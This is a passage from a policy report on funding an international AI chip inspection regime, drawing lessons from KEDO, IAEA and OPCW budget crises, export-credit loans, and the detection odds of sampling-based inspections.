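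South Korea agreed to pay 70% of the estimated $4.6 billion and Japan about $1 billion, which left a gap of almost $400 million. The United States led the fundraising for the oil. It expected to spend $20 million to $30 million a year on the whole project, which Aoki calls a vast underestimate. Republicans, who were largely hostile to the deal, won control of Congress within weeks of its signing. Oil deliveries were often late, and in 1998 Congress cut the $35 million set aside for oil. The United States later restored the money with new conditions, including progress on North Korea's missiles, according to NTI's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*.

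The lenders, Japan and South Korea, also had grievances. Neither had taken part in negotiating the deal. In 38 North's *Reflections on KEDO* (2012), KEDO's first director, Stephen Bosworth, recalled that both were convinced, "with some reason", that the United States had brought them in to pay for American foreign policy.

Construction was slow. KEDO signed the main building contract only in December 1999, and workers poured the first concrete for the plant in August 2002. That October, according to US officials, North Korea admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. KEDO stopped oil deliveries from December. By KEDO's account, North Korea then expelled the IAEA's inspectors, announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted the frozen facility at Yongbyon. KEDO suspended construction in December 2003 and ended the project in May 2006.

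By then KEDO had spent $1.56 billion, of which South Korea had provided $1.13 billion. North Korea refused to return about $44.5 million of buildings and equipment. When KEDO asked for compensation, North Korea demanded $5.7 billion in return, according to The Korea Times' *NK demands $5.7 bil. over failed energy project* (2011). South Korea had borrowed the money it lent. By 2024 it had recovered none of the 1.37 trillion won of principal and had spent 1.88 trillion won on interest, according to Asia Economy's *North Korea Nuclear Development Halts "Inter-Korean Light Water Reactor" Project*.

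The project partly succeeded. Inspectors monitored the freeze for about eight years, at a cost of roughly $195 million a year excluding the oil. Paying in stages limited the loss to about a third of the planned total, and KEDO never delivered the key nuclear components. But the inspectors were watching the frozen reactors, and the deal collapsed over a programme located elsewhere. Similarly, a loan for a declared data centre would do little to reveal a hidden one.

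KEDO's members also left out the grid upgrade that the reactors needed. North Korea's electrical grid could not have handled the output of even one reactor, and Aoki reports that no member wanted to pay for the upgrade, which would have cost more than $1 billion. Lenders financing chips should first make sure that the borrower has the electricity to run them.

### Grants for securing Soviet weapons

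Under the Nunn-Lugar programme, which began in 1991, the United States used grants instead of loans to pay for guarding and destroying the weapons of the former Soviet Union. Every missile destroyed was a lasting gain even though Russia ended most of the cooperation in the 2010s, whereas KEDO's half-built reactors were of no use to anyone.

For an AI agreement, this suggests grants for monitoring equipment and loans for data centres. Taps earn no revenue to repay a loan, and they cost only $11.4 million per site in the reference version of the sample regime. A data centre has customers, so it can normally make loan payments.

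### What current AI lenders require

Governments already finance AI exports, mainly to help their own companies sell abroad. The Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM), the government's export credit agency, launched its ExportAI Initiative in May 2026. EXIM (2026) said the initiative could unlock "potentially billions" in financing. Medium-term deals can receive insurance and loan guarantees, and long-term deals can also receive direct loans. Long-term support could pay for building data centres abroad, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Export-Import Bank set to consider framework backing US AI exports* (2026).

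EXIM now calls the programme ExportSI, after an executive order in September replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. The bank offers its more flexible terms for technologies that the Commerce Department has designated, and it requires a reasonable assurance of repayment. Its description of the programme includes no requirement that buyers admit inspectors.

The Commerce Department sets security terms when it decides which export packages to designate. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) asks companies to describe their cybersecurity measures and identify destinations, users and uses that might raise export-control problems. It bars consortium members owned or controlled by "countries of concern". These conditions mostly bind the seller, and none gives an international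 inspector access to the finished site. Companies had submitted 78 applications by July, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

A borrower also has to trust that the lender will still exist when later payments are due. Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline* that Congress must renew the Export-Import Bank's mandate by December or let the bank close. KEDO's late oil deliveries show how quickly a promise loses value when a legislature has not yet funded it.

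Pax Silica, a US-led group of states formed in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, comes closer to rewarding membership. The State Department has tested a service to speed up purchases by member governments, according to Tom's Hardware. In March 2026 the department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no record of how much of that money the government had committed.

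A separate Pax Silica project, worth up to $50 million, would verify cargo cryptographically, starting in Panama. It could help an inspectorate track new chips to their destination, but it would not show how they were used after they arrived.

Chinese state banks have financed telecoms networks and other digital infrastructure abroad for years, often with Chinese companies such as Huawei as suppliers. Their contracts are rarely public, so it is hard to know what security terms they include. Development banks' loan terms come closest to an inspection clause. The World Bank's standard conditions require borrowers to let its staff visit the projects it finances. But those staff check how borrowers spend the money, and a bank would need quite different experts to check what a data centre computes.

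### What a cheap loan is worth to the borrower

If the $1 billion loan's interest rate is two percentage points below the market rate, the borrower saves about $20 million in the first year. If it repays $200 million at the end of each year, the annual saving falls by $4 million each year, and the total over five years is $60 million.

With the missing parts included, the reference version of the sample regime costs $4 billion to $6 billion a year for hardware worth $930 billion. At the same rate, the cost for a $1 billion site would be about $4.3 million to $6.5 million a year, or $22 million to $32 million over five years. A borrower that paid all of this itself would still gain $28 million to $38 million. These figures are illustrative and leave out lost output.

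Lost output could easily turn the borrower's gain into a loss. At the rate in the Carnegie study, the site would earn about $510 million a year. A lasting 1% loss of output would cost the borrower about $5 million a year, which would use up most of the gain. A bandwidth cap that cut revenue by 10% would cost $51 million a year, more than twice the first year's saving on interest. So a cheap loan could compensate a state for accepting inspectors, but probably not strict technical limits.

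The lender gives up the $60 million and also risks the principal. If it thought there was a 10% chance of losing half the loan, it would have to add $50 million in expected losses.

### Whether the leverage would last

The lender has most influence before it pays for the chips. Once they arrive, the borrower's remaining benefit is the interest it saves, which shrinks as it repays the debt. In the fifth year it would save only $4 million, slightly less than the cost of inspection. If it expelled the inspectors, its 21,500 chips could match the computation used to train Grok 4 in about nine months, assuming they ran at half their 8-bit speed.

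Chips are a riskier reward than KEDO's reactors, which were meant to replace more dangerous ones, because a lender would be handing over what the regime exists to control. The loans would also add to the inspectors' work, since every $10 billion would pay for about 215,000 chips, enough to fill five average sites. Some borrowers would have bought chips anyway, and their loans would bring those chips under inspection without adding to the total.

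Loans for chips could give lenders more chances to require inspections than loans for reactors, which run for decades. Operators in the Carnegie study's model replace their chips every four years, so a borrower would soon need new finance, and the lender could attach an inspection clause each time. A short loan also avoids leaving a government in debt for obsolete hardware, a debt that its successor might well resent and refuse to pay.

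Leasing would let the lender keep legal ownership of the chips, but KEDO also claimed ownership of its equipment in North Korea and didn't get it back. Renting out computing time on chips outside the recipient country would be safer, because the lender could cut off access immediately. Many governments would find this much less attractive, since they want a data centre at home to avoid depending on someone else's.

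A lender may also hesitate to enforce its own terms. Kerr reports in *U.S., Allies End North Korea Reactor Project* that the United States repeatedly pressed KEDO's board to end the project, while South Korea, which had lent the most, resisted. Its reasons were diplomatic as well as financial. Still, a bank owed $1 billion has an obvious motive to forgive a missed inspection. An interest rate that rose automatically when the inspectorate reported a breach would give the bank less discretion.

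Competition between lenders is probably the hardest problem. If a rival offered the same loan at one point below the market rate and without inspections, the loan with inspections would still save the borrower $10 million more in the first year, which exceeds the cost of inspection. That advantage would disappear if the rival matched the inspected loan's rate. Many rich countries already follow common minimum terms for export credit under an OECD arrangement, but China does not take part. The United States and China would need to agree that neither would finance large data centres without an inspection clause.

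Control over chip sales could support such a deal, because a lender with no chips to finance can't undercut its rivals. The proposed rule that only states with a certified regime may import advanced chips would shut out lenders that depend on foreign suppliers, though not those with chipmakers at home. It would also give states a reason to admit inspectors without a subsidy, so the lender could save its money for states that cannot afford to comply.

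## Planning for late payments and too few inspectors

An inspectorate with a sensible budget can still run short of cash because states pay late, or short of inspectors because it can't hire them. The nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates both ran short of cash in 2026. An AI inspectorate would be more vulnerable to such shortages than either of them.

### The cash crisis at the IAEA

The IAEA's financial rules make contributions due on 1 January or 30 days after the agency asks for them, whichever is later. Many states pay much later. According to the EU (2025), whose members had all paid, Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board of Governors in November 2025 that late payments had left the agency seriously short of cash. The following May, the EU called the growth in unpaid contributions unprecedented. The €124.2 million outstanding was nearly a third of what members had owed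 for 2025.

In June Grossi told the board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members had still not paid, including those with the largest contributions, according to a statement by the EU (2026). In their September commentary in The Korea Times, *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, Carlson and Tilemann blame the United States and China. The regular budget is about €37 million a month, so operating from mid-August to the end of the year would take about €166 million. The two countries' contributions for 2026 total €194 million, enough to cover this.

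Grossi also warned that without significant payments the agency would soon be unable to meet its legal obligations, which include inspections under its safeguards agreements. The agency looked for savings, including cuts to staff benefits. Its inspectors were still visiting Iran's Bushehr power plant in September, so it did get past mid-August, but Carlson and Tilemann described the crisis as ongoing. Grossi had been in a similar position in September 2023, when he said he did not know whether he could pay salaries a month later (World Nuclear News, *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*).

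In late November, the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). Its head told staff that operational activities would pause in December, and the organization may have to suspend the destruction of banned munitions in Syria.

Being useful to the largest payer apparently does not protect an agency's funding. Stricker (2026) notes in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the State Department had identified the two affected agencies as directly advancing US national security.

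### The largest payers would also be the most inspected

As nuclear-weapon states, the United States and China are inspected by the IAEA only at facilities they volunteer, so their late payments mostly weaken the checks on other countries. If they paid late under an AI agreement, they would weaken the checks on themselves, because they hold about 82% of the chips.

The sample regime's figures, though again only illustrative, suggest the size of the problem. The reference version spends $200 million a year on inspectors and perhaps $370 million on analysts and headquarters, for a total of $570 million. At OPCW rates, the United States would owe about $125 million of this. If it paid nothing and the inspectorate took the whole loss out of the budget for inspectors, $75 million of that budget would be left. If the number of chips examined fell in proportion to that budget, the chance of catching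 a given violation would drop from 90% to about 58%. If China also withheld its share, the loss would exceed the budget for inspectors.

A real inspectorate would spread the cuts more widely than this. But much of its headquarters spending is probably fixed in the short run, so inspections would still be cut by more than their share. A state planning a violation could therefore save money and reduce its chance of being caught if it didn't pay its contribution.

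The IAEA's only penalty for late payment is that members more than two years in arrears lose their vote. Carlson and Tilemann think this has been enough to deter prolonged default. A forbidden training run takes months, so a penalty that applies only after two years would do little against it.

### What a smaller sample does to detection

When inspectors pick chips at random, a smaller sample misses more violations, but the increase isn't proportional to the cut in sample size. If a full sample misses a violation 10% of the time, a sample *k* times as large misses it 0.1ᵏ of the time. With half the checks, inspectors would miss the violation about 32% of the time (the square root of 0.1) and catch it about 68% of the time.

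| What happens to the sample | Checks as a share of those needed | Chance of catching the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 100% | 90% |
| A quarter of the checks lost | 75% | 82% |
| Half the checks lost | 50% | 68% |
| No cut, but a violation needs a third as many chips | 33% | 54% |
| No cut, but a violation needs a ninth as many chips | 11% | 23% |

The last two rows show the effect of a fixed budget if the compute needed for a given level of AI ability falls threefold each year. After two years on a fixed budget, the inspectorate would be worse off than if it had lost half its checks at the start. Inflation is a much smaller problem. If prices rose 3.8% a year, the increase the IAEA requested but did not get, a frozen budget would lose about 17% of its value in five years, and the chance of detection would fall to about 85%. Fixing the inspectorate's budget in cash terms for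 several years is probably a mistake, even if every member pays on time.

For very large violations, doubling the number of checks is a cheap precaution against losing some of them. A 90% chance of catching a violation that uses 10,000 chips takes only 4,600 checks a year, or five inspectors' time. Doubling that would raise the chance to 99%, for about $1.25 million in extra pay and $12 million in extra idle time for operators. The inspectorate could then lose half its checks and still have a 90% chance of detection. For a violation of 100 chips, doubling the checks would take another 460 inspectors and cost $115 million in pay alone.

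The timing of the cuts also matters. If the inspectorate dropped a month's worth of checks but spread the loss over the year, its chance of detection would fall only to 88%. If it instead announced a month-long pause, operators would know exactly when no inspectors would come. During that time, a site the size of New Carlisle could do as much computing in just over five days as 10,000 chips do in a year.

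Taps reduce this danger if they keep running and operators have to keep the records, because inspectors can then check the missing month when they return. The samples from internal taps are the hardest records to keep because they take up so much storage. Keeping them for a month instead of a week would take about €14 million of extra drives at the average site.

Without such records, a gap can be hard to repair. The IAEA (2026) said in June that it had gone almost a year without access to the Iranian facilities attacked in June 2025. It had lost "continuity of knowledge" (its unbroken account of where nuclear material is) for stocks that included 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. War caused that gap, but an inspectorate that stopped visiting for a year because it ran out of money could lose track of chips in the same way. At 1,000 chips per inspector per year, examining every chip at one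 average site would take 40 inspector-years and cost $10 million.

### What a hiring ceiling does to resident inspection

A shortage of inspectors affects resident inspection most, because staffing one post around the clock takes five inspectors. If the sample regime could never employ more than 800 inspectors, it could staff two posts per site at only 80 of the 500 sites. Even if those 80 included the ten largest, 56% of the chips would be at sites with no inspectors.

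The mixed arrangement is much less vulnerable to a shortage of inspectors. A hundred residents could watch the ten largest sites around the clock, and the other 700 inspectors could visit each remaining site three or four times a year. With a ceiling of 400 inspectors, the largest sites would keep their residents and the others would get about three visits every two years.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would keep unverified chips switched off, so a shortage of inspectors would also cause a shortage of computing power. Operators might then offer to pay for the missing inspectors.

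The number of people an inspectorate would have to hire is less certain than these sums suggest. Carlson and Tilemann say the IAEA has some 800 inspectors, while Shavit cites 280 active ones in 2021. The larger figure may include staff who rarely travel. If all 800 share the agency's 14,000 field days, each spends about 18 days a year in the field, and the sample regime's 40,000 days would take nearly 2,300 people. Their cost, about $570 million, happens to match the combined allowance for inspectors, analysts and headquarters, but the inspectorate would have to recruit almost three times as many people as the reference version's 800 inspectors.

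### Fewer visits and more machines

The IAEA already relies heavily on equipment. In 2025 it maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

Replacing visits with equipment may not save money. At the assumed price of $1 million per site, cameras and sensors for the sample regime would cost $100 million a year over five years, as much as the inspectorate would save by halving its visits. But cameras keep recording when there is no money for flights. Someone still has to repair them and look at the pictures, so equipment can keep an inspectorate working through a funding shortage of a few months, but probably not one of a few years.

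Random visits at short notice make better use of the inspectors who remain. If the sample regime made 1,000 visits a year instead of 2,000 and chose the site at random each time, the average site would have two visits a year and about one in seven would have none. But an operator could never be sure that the next visit was months away. Doubling the travel allowance to pay for late bookings would cost $16 million, so the inspectorate would still save about $84 million. Signatories would have to agree in advance to issue visas and admit inspectors within a day or two, and that agreement may be harder to get than the money.

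Giving priority to the largest sites costs little, as the mixed arrangement shows, but the inspectorate would still need to visit the others. The sites outside the top ten hold about 26,500 chips each on average, more than enough for a 10,000-chip violation. If inspectors stopped visiting them, operators would know they could commit a violation there without being inspected.

### Reserves, advance payment and gifts

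The IAEA uses a reserve, the Working Capital Fund, to bridge late payments. In May the EU (2026) backed a proposal to raise it to one-twelfth of the regular budget, about €37 million, with details to be discussed in 2027. If the United States and China withheld their 44% share of the budget and everyone else's money arrived evenly through the year, a fund of that size would run out in about ten weeks.

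An AI inspectorate would need a much larger reserve. If a yearly bill of $1 billion were divided at OPCW rates, replacing both countries' payments for a year would take about $420 million. At 6% interest, tying up that money would cost $25 million a year, less than the price of 13 days' output at one average site. The reserve would have to be twice as large to cover the two years before a debtor lost its vote. States that are likely to withhold their dues probably won't pay into a reserve meant to cover the shortfall, so a one-off charge on new chips looks like a better source. A charge of about $13 on each of 33 million chips would raise the $420 million.

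A reserve helps only if states eventually pay. According to the FAO's accounts for the end of August, the United Kingdom had paid nothing for 2026 but owed nothing from earlier years, so a reserve would cover the delay. The United States also owed more than a full year's dues from earlier years, so a reserve would not be enough.

If members deposited each year's contribution before the year began, the inspectorate would know in December what it could afford. Members would together lose about $60 million in interest on a $1 billion budget. Legislatures that vote money one year at a time may not be able to promise early payment. The UN has had to accept a more limited remedy. In June 2026 the General Assembly changed its financial rules to ease cash shortages temporarily, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform*.

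Voluntary gifts are the usual way to cover a funding shortfall, but the IAEA's experience with them is discouraging. Carlson and Tilemann write that from the 1980s a group of mostly Western contributors pressed UN bodies to stop their budgets growing faster than inflation, and later to stop them growing at all. Some of the same governments then paid separately for programmes they considered vital, which kept the work going, but on the donors' terms. An AI inspectorate could accept gifts for drives, spare taps and training without much harm, as long as the donor had no say in which sites used them.

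### Staff lent by governments

Governments can also lend staff. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council set up in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons, depended on experts whose governments kept paying them. UNSCOM got skilled people quickly and cheaply this way, but they still had ties to their employers at home.

Iraq accused the inspectors of spying, and in January 1999 US officials told The New York Times that American spies had worked undercover on the teams. By then the inspectors had left Iraq ahead of American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never went back. The Security Council replaced it with UNMOVIC, which employed its inspectors as UN staff and paid them out of Iraq's oil revenue.

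In the sample regime, borrowing 400 of the 800 inspectors would shift $100 million a year from the inspectorate's budget to the governments that lend them. The risk of borrowed inspectors passing information home would be greater than it was in Iraq, because the United States and China have the most people able to review training code, and what those people would see is worth a great deal to companies at home.

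Lent staff could still train others or test equipment before it goes to a site. They could also work openly as national inspectors. The draft treaty, for example, pairs one American inspector with one Chinese inspector, and nobody expects either to be neutral.

### Scarce skills and borrowed computing

An inspectorate may struggle to fill its posts even when it has the money. The EU's AI Office, which enforces EU rules on general-purpose AI models, has struggled to hire even though it is part of the European Commission, a large and stable employer. Public bodies usually pay on fixed scales, while AI companies bid against one another for the same engineers. Cutting benefits to save money makes hiring harder, and the EU has said it hopes the IAEA's savings on retired staff's health insurance will not hurt recruitment.

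Paying the few specialists properly would be fairly cheap. With one inspector in five at $600,000 a year, as assumed earlier, a staff of 800 would cost an extra $56 million, about 4% of the reference version's $1.33 billion. It may be harder to persuade member states to let some inspectors earn more than those states' own senior officials.

Computing power is scarce as well. For one investigation concerning OpenAI, METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used $400,000 of computing credits that the company had paid for. An evaluator that relies on such credits may find it harder to pay for its next investigation if the company dislikes the current one, though this doesn't mean METR's findings were biased.

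$400,000 is a small sum for an inspectorate. At the Carnegie study's rental price of $10 per chip-hour, it buys 40,000 chip-hours, which is what the average site runs in one hour. A hundred investigations of that size each year would cost $40 million. An inspectorate should be able to pay this from its own budget, and cutting it would be a poor way to save money.

### A cheap regime or false assurance

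The argument for a cheap regime is that it could keep working through a dispute with its two largest payers, the United States and China, while one that depended on 5,000 resident inspectors could not. At OPCW rates, the other members would contribute about $330 million of the $570 million budget for inspectors, analysts and headquarters. That would pay for the cheapest version of the sample regime, with boundary taps and 400 visiting inspectors, and leave about $210 million for the office.

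Critics can answer that a thin regime is worse than none if governments believe its reports. How much governments can learn from a clean report depends on how likely inspectors are to detect a violation. Suppose that, before any inspection, there is a 10% chance that a state is committing a given violation. If inspectors would detect it 90% of the time, a clean report lowers that chance to about 1%. If they would detect it 68% of the time, the chance falls to about 3%. If they would detect it only 23% of the time, the chance is still about 8%, so the other signatories learn almost nothing from the report.

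A regime that has lost half its checks is still well worth having, but one that has fallen two years behind improvements in algorithms may not be. Both would issue the same clean report. To show the difference, the inspectorate could publish, with each year's results, the smallest violation it had a 90% chance of catching. The IAEA set a good example in its report on Iran by stating plainly what it could no longer verify.

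The cheap regime seems the better choice for an agreement aimed at violations involving thousands of chips, provided that its taps keep recording through any gap in funding. It would not work for the draft treaty's limit of 16 chips. Sampling at that level already takes 2,900 inspectors, and if an agreement's members can't count on having the money to pay them, they should set a higher limit.
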